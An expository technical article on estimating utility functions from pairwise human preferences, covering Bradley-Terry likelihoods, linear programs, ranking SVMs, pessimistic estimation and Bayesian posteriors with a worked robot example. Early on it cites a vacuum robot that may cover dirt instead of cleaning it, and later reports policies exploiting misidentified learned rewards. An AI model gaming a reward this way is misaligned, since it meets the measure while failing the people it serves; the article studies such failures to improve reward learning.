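# Improving utility estimation in preference-based inverse reinforcement learning

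## The estimation problem: from comparisons to a utility function

Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning (PBIRL) methods infer what a person wants from a machine by showing the person pairs of behaviours and recording which one they prefer. The methods use these answers to estimate a utility function, a numerical approximation of the person's own criterion. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves behaviour by trial and error, can then optimise that function. Estimating the function is the hard part because many different functions usually fit the small number of answers equally well.

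Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a hand-written reward function, and writing one often goes wrong. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once its camera detects no more dirt, and so may cover the dirt up instead of removing it. The survey also cites a cancer-treatment task in which a patient's death should carry an infinite penalty. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one.

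With comparisons, the person does not have to choose these numbers. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that people find comparisons much easier to give than demonstrations, but that each answer carries at most one bit of information and asking a person thousands of questions is often impractical. Developers of language models face the same trade-off. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes learning from pairwise comparisons as central to aligning such models with human preferences. The estimation problem is easier to see in small control tasks, though, where a few numbers can describe a behaviour.

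### Decision processes without a reward

A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the actions available in them, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a discount factor γ that makes later steps count for less. It usually also includes a reward for each step, which PBIRL leaves out.

A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. A feature vector φ(s) describes each state with a short list of numbers, such as speed or distance from a wall. Adding up these vectors along a trajectory, with weight γᵗ at step t, gives the discounted feature sum:

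ψ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)

The return of a trajectory is its total discounted reward. In the simplest form of PBIRL, the utility of a state is linear in its features, u(s) = w·φ(s), so the counterpart of the return is U(τ) = w·ψ(τ), where ψ(τ) is the discounted sum of the feature vectors along the trajectory. The only unknown is the weight vector w. According to the survey by Wirth and colleagues, methods of this kind set γ = 1 when they score trajectories for comparison, because the person judging them should not have to think about discounting.

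The entropy of a distribution p, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out it is. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has zero entropy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far p departs from a second distribution q, and is zero only when the two are identical. The prior is the probability distribution over w before any comparison is observed, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers if w were the true weights.

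The entropy of a policy measures how random the behaviour is, while the entropy of the posterior over w measures how much uncertainty remains about what the person wants. The two are easy to confuse because they have the same formula.

### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in its original form works from demonstrations. An expert performs the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the expert's policy π* beats every alternative πᵢ. With linear rewards this becomes a set of inequalities, w·ψ(π*) > w·ψ(πᵢ), where ψ(π) is the feature sum that a policy produces on average. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the demonstrations amount to implicit preferences: the method assumes that the expert likes what the expert did better than most of what nobody has seen.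 In PBIRL the learner generates the trajectories itself and a person chooses between two of them, so both sides of every preference are explicit. The inequality keeps its shape and changes its contents:

w·ψ(preferred trajectory) > w·ψ(rejected trajectory)

One benefit is that computing the feature sum of a recorded trajectory takes only addition, whereas computing a policy's average feature sum requires knowing the transition rule, because the average depends on everything the policy might do.

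A second benefit of comparisons is that they can rank options that are not the best. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a single state with three actions, a, b and c, and an expert who always picks a. Any reward function that ranks a first explains this behavior perfectly, whatever order it gives to b and c. A person who compares b with c provides that order in one answer. The order matters for a learner that is still bad at the task, because b and c may be the only actions it can manage.

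The survey overstates a third benefit when it claims that IRL cannot improve on the expert's demonstrations because it cannot get feedback on new trajectories. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed only that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally, put a prior on how noisy its choices are, and recovered policies that did better than the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own reward function. However, an IRL learner with a fixed set of demonstrations cannot ask about a trajectory that the expert never showed.

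Neither demonstrations nor comparisons completely identify the weights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result that matching the expert's expected feature sums is enough to imitate the expert but does not determine a unique w. For comparisons, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that different reward functions can represent the same preferences.

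### The four-step cycle

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann organise the learning as a loop:

1. Estimate the utility function from all comparisons so far.
2. Improve the policy against that estimate. The algorithm rescores every state transition it has ever recorded with the new w, so old experience stays useful when the utility changes.
3. Run the new policy to collect new trajectories.
4. Ask the person for new comparisons, and return to step 1.

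The learner has no estimate in the first round, so it has to choose its queries (the pairs it shows to the person) at random. Later work uses much the same loop. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot arm attempts a task, a vision-language model labels the attempts instead of a person, and the program alternates between updating the reward function and the policy.

This loop is also why the learned function is called a "utility". An ordinary reward function is a fixed part of the task, but the function in step 1 changes as comparisons arrive, even if the person's preferences stay the same. The 2016 paper uses a separate name to mark this difference, and does not mean the utility of economics, which takes risk into account. The survey gives a further reason for the term, which is that the person may judge by a criterion that no function of single states can reproduce, while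 the learned function only has to lead to the same best policy. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) still uses the term, applying it to any learned score, including an advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average.

The estimate in step 1 affects the data later used to correct it in two ways. It determines what the policy in step 2 is optimized for, and therefore which trajectories are generated. It also affects which of them are compared, because in step 4 of the 2016 algorithm the learner selects the new trajectories with the highest estimated utility and has the person compare these with the best ones found so far. If an early estimate gives too little weight to some feature, trajectories rich in that feature become rare and the few that occur tend not to be selected, so the person may never make the comparison that would expose the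 mistake. Comparisons also reveal almost nothing about w when the policy has become almost deterministic in a predictable environment, because its trajectories are then nearly identical. When the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, as in the experiments of Taranovic and colleagues, the estimate cannot affect which pairs are compared.

Methods can use entropy and Bayesian inference at different steps of the cycle. A prior over w, or an entropy term in the likelihood, acts in step 1 and changes what the learner concludes from the same comparisons. A bonus for randomness in the policy, or a bound on the KL divergence between the new and old policies, acts in step 2 and changes which data the learner collects. A rule that picks queries for their expected information acts in step 4 and also changes the data.

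### The Bradley-Terry model

People make mistakes and contradict themselves, so a strict inequality for every answer asks too much. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns a difference in utility into a probability. Write Δ for the feature difference, the feature sum of the preferred trajectory τ⁺ minus that of the rejected trajectory τ⁻. Then:

P(τ⁺ ≻ τ⁻ | w) = exp(β U(τ⁺)) / [exp(β U(τ⁺)) + exp(β U(τ⁻))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·Δ))

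Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first form by exp(β U(τ⁺)) gives the second. The second form is the logistic function, so fitting the model by maximum likelihood is logistic regression on utility differences.

β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher utility. At β = 0 the person picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows the answers approach perfect consistency. For a utility difference of 1, the person chooses the better trajectory with probability 0.55 at β = 0.2, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. Zhou and Biyik call β a temperature, but it is an inverse temperature, because randomness ordinarily increases with temperature and here it decreases as β grows. In the 2016 paper, the same quantity appears as a shape factor, m, which sets the steepness of the curve.

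According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most preference-based methods still closely follow a formulation that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. It assumes that people tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward, and it uses a model such as Bradley-Terry to calculate the probability of each preference. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this assumption may not match how people choose.

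Even if the model is exactly right, comparisons don't fully determine the utility function. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's utility leaves the differences between utilities unchanged, and so the probabilities too. Doubling w and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, since only the product of w and β appears in the formula. A learned utility of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a learned utility function by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) and the behaviour it leads to.

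The model also constrains only the total utility of a trajectory. Taranovic and colleagues illustrate this with five-step segments whose totals are identical but whose credit for individual steps differs widely, so the same preference fits all of them. A linear utility reduces this ambiguity because it scores every step with the same weights, but it does not always remove it.

### A running example

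Suppose a robot carries a tray across a room, and we score its trajectories on two features, speed and smoothness. The utility of a trajectory with feature vector φ is w·φ, with w = (w₁, w₂), where w₁ weights speed and w₂ weights smoothness. A person has answered three queries.

| Comparison | Feature difference Δ | Condition for w·Δ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Δ₁ = (2, −1) | w₂ < 2w₁ |
| 2 | Δ₂ = (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ > 0 |
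| 3 | Δ₃ = (−1, 2) | w₂ > w₁/2 |

In the first comparison, the person accepted one unit less smoothness for two more units of speed. In the third, the person gave up speed for smoothness at the same rate. The second was easy because the preferred trajectory was both faster and smoother.

Conditions 1 and 3 together require w₁/2 < w₂ < 2w₁, which is possible only if both weights are positive. Condition 2 then holds automatically, because the second feature difference is the sum of the other two. The weights consistent with all three answers therefore form a cone in the positive quadrant, between the lines w₂ = w₁/2 and w₂ = 2w₁. A person who cared only about speed, with w = (1, 0), would have a utility difference of −1 in the third comparison and should have answered the other way.

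Before the first answer, w could point in any direction, a range of 360 degrees. The first answer narrows this to 180 degrees, the second to about 108 and the third to about 37. Weights within the remaining cone can still imply opposite choices. For example, (3, 2) and (2, 3) both lie in the cone. If the robot can gain one unit of speed by giving up one unit of smoothness, a feature difference of (1, −1), the first gives a utility difference of +1 and the second −1. A robot that optimises (3, 2) will make that trade wherever it can, and one that optimises (2, 3) will refuse it, although both sets of weights are consistent with all the person's answers.

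The answers rule out weights outside the cone only if the person never errs. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, someone who cares only about speed would still give the third answer about 27% of the time, so weights outside the cone become less plausible but not impossible. Every w inside the cone satisfies all three inequalities, so a method that returns a single w needs an additional rule to choose it.

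## Standard point estimators and where they fail

A point estimator adds a rule that picks one w from the cone. The common estimators differ in how they score a comparison based on its utility difference w·Δ and in how they keep w bounded. Several of them agree on the three answers in the running example, but adding one answer or changing the units is enough to make them disagree.

### Counting violated comparisons

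The most direct objective counts the comparisons that w gets wrong:

minimise Σₖ I(w·Δₖ ≤ 0)

Here I(·) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, which makes this the 0-1 loss. Wirth and colleagues (2016) list three problems with it. The true utility may not be linear in the features, the utility differences can be arbitrarily small, and many different w can reach the same count. In the running example, every w in the cone scores zero, including (0.001, 0.001), under which the robot is almost indifferent between any two trajectories. Wirth and colleagues address the linearity problem through their choice of features. In discrete tasks they use a tabular representation, which makes a linear function exact. In continuous tasks they use radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred on state-action samples the learner has already seen. The other two problems need a different objective.

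The count is also hard to minimise. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps where w crosses the boundary of a comparison, so its slope gives an optimiser no direction. It treats a near miss the same as a gross error, which leaves no way to trade one comparison off against another. Requiring w·Δ to exceed a positive threshold does not determine the scale of w either, because multiplying w by a large enough number lifts any positive w·Δ above the threshold.

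For these reasons, most methods use a continuous function of the utility difference. The survey by Wirth and colleagues lists the functions used for linear utilities. Below, x is w·Δ and n is the number of comparisons.

| Name | Score for one comparison | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | likelihood I(x > 0) | all violations count the same |
| Ranking SVM | loss max(0, 1 − x) | zero once x reaches 1 |
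| IRL | loss −x if x > 0, otherwise −2x | violations count double, and larger x always helps |
| Cumulative | likelihood Φ(x / (√2 σ)) | Φ is the normal distribution function, σ the noise in the answers |
| Sigmoid | likelihood 1 / (1 + exp(−m x)) | Bradley-Terry, with m in place of β |
| Combined | likelihood ((n − 1)/n) · I(x > 0) + (1/n) · sigmoid | satisfying a comparison outweighs widening a difference |
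| Integrated piecewise | likelihood ∫ c(x, ε) dε, for ε from 0 to a maximum | c rises in a straight line from 0 at x = −ε to 1 at x = ε |

The survey prints the 0/1 likelihood with its inequality reversed, which would reward violations. The table above follows the 2016 paper.

### The linear program

Ng and Russell published the first IRL algorithm in 2000. The 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues adapts it to comparisons between recorded trajectories:

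maximise Σₖ c(w·Δₖ), subject to −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight,
where c(x) = x if x > 0, and 2x otherwise

The box keeps w bounded, and the factor of 2 gives a violation twice the weight of an equally large success. Since c(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, a standard solver can solve the problem with one extra variable tₖ per comparison, maximising Σ tₖ subject to tₖ ≤ w·Δₖ and tₖ ≤ 2w·Δₖ. The program takes little compute and has no prior or shape factor to tune, but as Wirth and colleagues acknowledge, it only approximates the 0-1 loss.

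In the running example, the three feature differences add up to (2, 2), so the objective is at most 2w₁ + 2w₂, which the box limits to 4. The weights (1, 1) reach this maximum, with utility differences of 1, 2 and 1.

This solution lies in the middle of the cone only because the example is symmetric. Suppose the person faces comparison 1 six times and gives the same answer each time. The weights (1, 1) still satisfy all eight answers and score 9. The weights (1, −1) score 12, with 3 from each of the six repeats, 0 from comparison 2, and −6 from comparison 3. The program therefore returns weights that penalise smoothness and contradict one of the answers, even though other weights satisfy all eight.

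The choice of units causes a similar problem. If we record smoothness in units a tenth of the size, its numbers become ten times larger, and the program again returns (1, 1). In the old units, this weight vector is (1, 10), which lies outside the cone and violates comparison 1. Despite these weaknesses, Wirth and colleagues report that the program compared well with earlier methods in their control tasks.

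### Margin-based ranking

A ranking support vector machine (SVM) asks for a utility difference of at least 1 on every comparison and takes the smallest weights that come close to achieving it:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σₖ max(0, 1 − w·Δₖ)

The constant C sets how heavily a shortfall is penalized relative to larger weights. For C of 1 or more, the solution in the running example is again (1, 1). Comparisons 1 and 3, which have differences of exactly 1, determine the solution. Comparison 2 has a difference of 2 and does not affect it. Repeating comparison 1 six times does not change the solution, because increasing a difference that has already reached the margin does not reduce the penalty further. Changing the unit of smoothness also leaves the solution at (1, 1) in the original units.

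Without the limit on how much a comparison can lower the loss, w depends on how often the learner receives each answer. The survey by Wirth and colleagues describes a method that adds a multiple of Δ to w after every answer, which corresponds to the loss −x. This loss has no minimum, so w keeps growing with more passes over the data. In the running example, with a step size of 1, w is (2, 2) after one pass and (4, 4) after two.

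The SVM's margin of 1 is a convention that sets the unit of utility without any evidence about how reliably the person chooses. An SVM also gives no probabilities, so checking its calibration requires fitting a second model to its scores.

### Maximum likelihood

The Bradley-Terry model does give probabilities. With β fixed at 1, maximum likelihood chooses the w that makes the observed answers most probable:

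maximise −Σₖ log(1 + exp(−w·Δₖ))

The function is concave, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local maximum, but the function may have no maximum. Along the line w = (t, t), the probability of all three answers in the running example is 0.125 at t = 0, 0.47 at t = 1 and 0.987 at t = 5. It continues to rise towards 1 as t increases, without reaching it at any finite t.

The same thing happens whenever the data are separable, meaning that some w satisfies every comparison strictly. Doubling that w doubles every utility difference and so raises the probability of every observed answer. An optimiser still returns an estimate, because it stops after a set number of steps or when progress slows, but the scale of that estimate depends on the stopping rule rather than the person. Separable data are normal in PBIRL, where answers are few and features can be many. If the feature differences are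 linearly independent, then whatever the person answered, some w makes the utility of the chosen option exactly 1 higher in every comparison.

Contradictory answers remove this problem. Suppose the person sees the pair from comparison 2 again and chooses the other trajectory, which adds Δ₄ = (−1, −1). No w fits both answers, and scaling w up now makes one of them steadily less probable. By symmetry, the maximum lies on the line (t, t). Writing σ for the logistic function and setting the derivative to zero gives 2σ(2t) = 2 − σ(t), which holds at t ≈ 0.42, so the estimate is about (0.42, 0.42). It assigns a probability of 0.60 to each of the answers in comparisons 1 and 3, and 0.70 to the original answer in comparison 2. The last probability is above 0.50, even though the person chose each trajectory once, because comparisons 1 and 3 also favour the original answer.

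Among the other estimators, the fourth answer shrinks the SVM's weights to (0.5, 0.5) and leaves the linear program without a unique solution. Every w in the cone that fits inside the box now scores exactly zero, and so does w = (0, 0), which expresses no preference.

Without a penalty, the estimate of w is finite only if the person's answers are inconsistent, which is a poor condition to rely on. A penalty on the size of w, equivalent to a Gaussian prior, or a penalty that favours less certain predictions keeps the estimate finite even when the answers are perfectly consistent.

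### Cross-entropy training of neural utilities

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the linear utility with a deep neural network, so that nobody had to design features. They applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and answered the average query in three to five seconds. The network assigns a score to each step, and P̂ is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the summed scores of the two clips. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

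−Σ [μ(1) log P̂(clip 1 preferred) + μ(2) log P̂(clip 2 preferred)]

The label μ puts all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the person calls them equal. The dataset excludes pairs that the person cannot compare. Without ties, this is the same maximum likelihood estimation as before, with a network in place of w·φ.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that with unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss for each pair equals H(p) + KL(p‖p̂), where p is the person's true choice probability and p̂ is the model's. The entropy H(p) measures the randomness in the person's answers and doesn't depend on the utility function, so training can only reduce the KL divergence. The divergence is zero at the true utility function, but also at any other function that predicts the same probabilities on the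 pairs in the data.

Christiano and colleagues made two changes that are relevant to divergence. First, they assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which turns P̂ into 0.9 P̂ + 0.05. One surprising answer can then add at most −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss, whereas the plain loss has no upper limit. This protects the estimate from careless mistakes but does not by itself prevent divergence on separable data, because larger scores still bring the probability of every observed answer closer to its new maximum of 0.95. Second, they added an ℓ2 penalty on the network's parameters, which discourages this growth. They tuned its strength to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

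### What the answers leave undetermined

Even when an estimate is finite, the preference answers don't determine every part of it, such as its scale. The scale doesn't affect a policy that only maximises utility, but it matters when the learner weighs utility against something else, such as an entropy bonus.

Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot reveal a constant c added to the utility of every step. This constant can still change the policy when an episode can end early, because a positive c rewards the policy for every extra step and a negative c rewards it for finishing as soon as possible. Christiano and colleagues set c by convention when they normalised the learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, which they did partly because the comparisons do not determine the rewards' offset.

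A third problem occurs when a feature never differs between the trajectories in a pair. Suppose we add the robot's distance from bystanders to the tray example, and both trajectories in every pair so far have the same total for that feature. The third entry of every Δ is then zero, and w₃ disappears from the likelihood. The linear program may return any value between −1 and 1 for it. The SVM returns 0, which leaves the policy free to brush past people whenever that saves time. Combinations of features can cause the same problem. If speed and noise always rise together by the same amount, the data determine only the sum of their weights, not the individual weights.

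### High accuracy and bad behaviour

A feature that varies in the data can still mislead if it tends to correlate with what the person cares about. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target; in Feeding, a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

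For each task, they trained an expert policy on a known true reward, then added varying amounts of noise to the policy to produce a mix of good and bad trajectories. They used cross-entropy to train a network with two hidden layers to predict reward from 52,326 comparisons, labelled using the true reward. They then optimised the learned reward for a million steps with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. As a control, they optimised the true reward with the same algorithm. The results are averages over three runs.

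| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | True return, learned reward / true reward | Success rate, learned reward / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks the learned reward gave a higher score to the bad policy trained on it than to the good one (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher), so the fault lay in the reward and not the optimiser. In Reacher the arm folded up and spun very fast, because high speed had gone with slightly higher reward in the training data. In Feeding nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth rather than the absolute distance. It therefore gave its highest scores to a spoon moving past the mouth and behind the patient's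 head.

The test comparisons could not reveal this because they came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data. The figure of 52,326 comparisons also makes the dataset look more varied than it is. It is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so the network was probably trained on only a few hundred distinct behaviours.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

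- Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint velocities greatly improved Reacher. It did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward really does depend on.
- Noisy answers made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.
- Hiding the food particles from the reward model cut success in Feeding from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same information hidden, still succeeded 99% of the time.
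- In Itch Scratching neither more data nor a larger network helped, but adding a ready-made input that recorded whether the robot had scratched improved performance drastically.

The answers were synthetic, and the dataset was fixed before the policy started to learn. In the four-step cycle, a person would eventually see the spinning arm and reject it. The study is therefore stronger evidence against trusting a single estimate from a fixed dataset than against using comparisons. A good score on held-out comparisons, a common check on a utility function, offers little protection against this kind of failure.

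### When maximum likelihood converges

Zhu and colleagues give conditions under which the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ approaches the true weights w₀. They begin with single-step decisions and assume that the utility is linear in known features, that the person answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, that no feature vector is longer than L, and that the true weight vector is no longer than B. They also require the weights to sum to zero, which removes the undetermined constant. The estimator searches only among weights that meet these limits, so the estimate stays finite even when the data are separable.

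Let Σ be the average of ΔΔᵀ over the n comparisons, a matrix that records how often and how strongly the data vary in each direction. With d features, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

√[(ŵ − w₀)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (ŵ − w₀)] ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²]

where C is a constant and λ is a small positive number that the analyst chooses. If λ is negligible, the square of the left side is the average squared error in the predicted utility differences, taken over the pairs in the data. It shrinks in proportion to d/n. The bound makes no promise about directions in which the data never vary, since errors there do not enter the left side.

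The factor γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function within the allowed range. The lemma computes it from LB, but the proof uses 2LB, the largest utility difference that the assumptions permit. If that difference is 2, 1/γ is about 10, and if it is 10, 1/γ is about 22,000. When one option is far better than the other, the person almost always picks it, so their choice provides little information about how much better it is.

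Convergence in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour, as a small example from the same paper shows. There are four actions:

| Action | Features | True utility under w₀ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data consist of n − 1 comparisons between a₁ and a₂, which give information only about the second weight, and one comparison between a₂ and a₃, which is the only evidence about the first weight. With probability 0.27, the person gives the less likely answer to that one comparison, preferring a₂. The estimate of the first weight is then usually positive, and a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated utility, chooses a₁ or a₂. The true utility of either action is at least 1 lower than that of a₄. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss stays above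 0.1 however large n becomes. Their theorem is stated for every n above 1, but one step of the proof assumes more than 500 comparisons.

The convergence result still holds because the error in the first weight counts for only 1/n of the average error. The greedy policy does not scale down that error. It picks the action with the highest estimate, which may be highest because the data about that action are poor. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times each, the estimation error fell as predicted, but the greedy policy did not improve.

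### Pessimistic estimation

The repair that Zhu and colleagues propose keeps ŵ and changes how the learner uses it. They take all the weights that satisfy the error bound and judge each policy by the worst of them. For a policy with average features φ, this worst case is

ŵ·(φ − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ − v)‖

where f is the right side of the error bound and v is a fixed reference point. The first term is the ordinary estimate. The second is a penalty that grows when the policy's features point in directions that the data rarely cover. The reference point is there because comparisons only reveal differences, so it makes sense to measure every policy from something familiar. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data.

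In the example, with a₃ as the reference, 100 comparisons and a negligible λ, the factor that multiplies f is about 1 for a₄ and about 10 for a₁ and a₂. As n grows, f shrinks like 1/√n, but the factor for a₁ and a₂ grows like √n, so the penalty on a₄ vanishes while the penalty on the two bad actions stays constant. For small n, the pessimistic rule may choose a₃, which gives a loss of only 0.1. The rule's loss falls towards zero at a rate of 1/√n, and Zhu and colleagues prove that for linear utilities no method can improve on its worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

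This guarantee requires only that the data cover the best policy. If they don't, the same argument shows that the rule does nearly as well as any policy the data do cover. In the four-step cycle this caution is a drawback, because a learner that avoids unfamiliar behaviour will not produce the trajectories that could correct its estimate. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner free to ask questions should instead compare pairs whose feature difference the past data cover worst.

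They also extend the theory beyond single-step decisions. For whole trajectories, they replace single feature vectors with summed features and obtain a similar bound, although their pessimistic policy then requires a known transition rule. When a person ranks several options at once, splitting the ranking into pairs still gives an estimate that converges, but fitting a model of the full ranking is more precise. For utilities that are not linear in their parameters, their bound contains a term that does not shrink with more data, and they leave open how to remove it.

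That last gap matters for neural networks, where nobody can compute the worst case exactly. Zhu and colleagues see a practical substitute in the penalties that language model developers use to keep a policy close to its starting point. But when Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for departing from the training data, using a second learned model to measure the departure, performance got worse because the policy exploited that model too.

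## Bayesian posteriors over linear utilities

A penalty on the size of w keeps a point estimate finite when the person's answers are perfectly consistent. The prior in a Bayesian method has the same effect, but the method assigns a probability to every weight vector instead of returning a single one. The update rule has changed little in recent work. *CRED* (2026), which designs environments in which a person's answers will be informative, still multiplies a prior over reward weights by the likelihood of each answer.

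### From prior to posterior

For the tray-carrying robot, take the prior N(0, I), under which each weight independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Take the Bradley-Terry likelihood with β = 1. The posterior density is then

p(w | answers) ∝ exp(−½‖w‖²) · σ(w·Δ₁) · σ(w·Δ₂) · σ(w·Δ₃)

where σ is the logistic function. To turn this product into a density, we would divide it by its integral over all w. That constant is the same for every w, so we can compare candidates without it.

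| w | Prior factor | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| (0.59, 0.59) | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| (1, 0) | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| (1, 1) | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| (2, 2) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

For large weights, the prior falls faster than the likelihood rises, so their product has a peak. This peak is the MAP estimate, the most probable weight vector. By symmetry, it has the form (t, t), and setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero gives t = σ(−t) + σ(−2t), so t ≈ 0.59.

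The MAP estimate is still a point estimate with penalty ½‖w‖². The Bayesian method also gives probabilities for all other values of w.

### The spread around the peak

A common way to summarise these probabilities is to replace the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the MAP estimate, with the same curvature there. The steeper the log posterior falls away from its peak in some direction, the smaller the variance in that direction. For a unit vector u, the curvature is

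1 + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)(u·Δₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability that the MAP weights assign to answer k. The 1 comes from the prior, and pₖ(1 − pₖ) is the second derivative of the logistic loss. The three probabilities are 0.64, 0.77 and 0.64, which give factors of 0.229, 0.180 and 0.229.

| | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison 1 | 0.229 × 0.5 = 0.115 | 0.229 × 4.5 = 1.032 |
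| Comparison 2 | 0.180 × 2 = 0.359 | 0.180 × 0 = 0 |
| Comparison 3 | 0.229 × 0.5 = 0.115 | 0.229 × 4.5 = 1.032 |
| Curvature | 1.59 | 3.06 |
| Variance = 1 / curvature | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The direction (1, 1) is the overall scale of the utility, and (1, −1) is the trade-off between speed and smoothness. The prior variance was 1 along both directions. Only comparisons 1 and 3 reduced the variance along the trade-off.

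Much of the posterior's probability lies outside the cone of consistent weights. The prior puts about 10% of its probability inside the cone, and the Gaussian approximation to the posterior puts only about 37% there. Three answers are weak evidence if people err as often as Bradley-Terry with β = 1 implies.

### A likelihood that counts first and measures second

In their 2016 paper, Wirth and colleagues use the combined likelihood, which keeps the 0-1 loss but also separates weights that satisfy the same comparisons. For n comparisons, each one contributes

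((n − 1)/n) · I(w·Δ > 0) + (1/n) · σ(m w·Δ)

The step function supplies most of the value and the sigmoid the rest. This is a proper model of a person who answers perfectly with probability (n − 1)/n and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry with slope m. A Bradley-Terry answer is wrong with probability at most 1/2, so the model expects at most half a mistake in the whole dataset, however large n is.

A satisfied comparison contributes a factor between 1 − 1/(2n) and 1 to the likelihood, and a violated one contributes less than 1/(2n). Widening the differences on all the satisfied comparisons therefore raises the likelihood by at most a factor of about 1.65, while satisfying a violated comparison raises it by a factor of at least 2n − 1. In the tray example with m = 1, the plain logistic likelihood favours (1, 1) over the speed-only weights (1, 0) by a factor of 2.7, and the mixture favours them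 by a factor of 10.

Wirth and colleagues say that satisfying another comparison is always worth more than increasing the margins. That is true when some w satisfies every comparison, but it can fail when the answers conflict, because the mixture can give a higher likelihood to weights that narrowly violate two comparisons than to weights that badly violate one. With ten comparisons and m = 1, weights that violate one comparison by 10 units have a likelihood below 0.000005, while weights that violate two comparisons by 0.01 have a likelihood of at least 0.0016.

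The weighting also depends on n. With a single comparison, the step function disappears and the likelihood is purely logistic. Because of this dependence on n, each new answer changes the assumed reliability of the earlier ones. The learner therefore can't multiply the previous posterior by the new answer's likelihood and has to recompute the posterior from all the answers.

The step function is constant inside the cone, so with it alone the most probable weights would sit at the cone's tip, where the weights are zero and the robot has no preferences. Adding the sigmoid moves the MAP estimate to about (0.19, 0.19), which is a third as long as the estimate under the logistic likelihood. The posterior mean averages over all weights, so it stays away from zero even with the step function alone, at about (0.87, 0.87).

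### Sampling from the posterior

The jumps in this likelihood rule out the curvature calculation, so Wirth and colleagues draw samples instead. They use elliptical slice sampling, which Murray, Adams and MacKay published in 2010 for models with a Gaussian prior. From the current weights w, one update works as follows:

1. Draw a second vector v from the prior.
2. Multiply the likelihood of w by a random number between 0 and 1, and use the result as a threshold.
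3. Pick a random angle θ and propose w′ = w cos θ + v sin θ, a point on the ellipse through w and v.
4. Accept w′ if its likelihood exceeds the threshold. Otherwise narrow the range of angles towards θ = 0, where w′ = w, and pick again.

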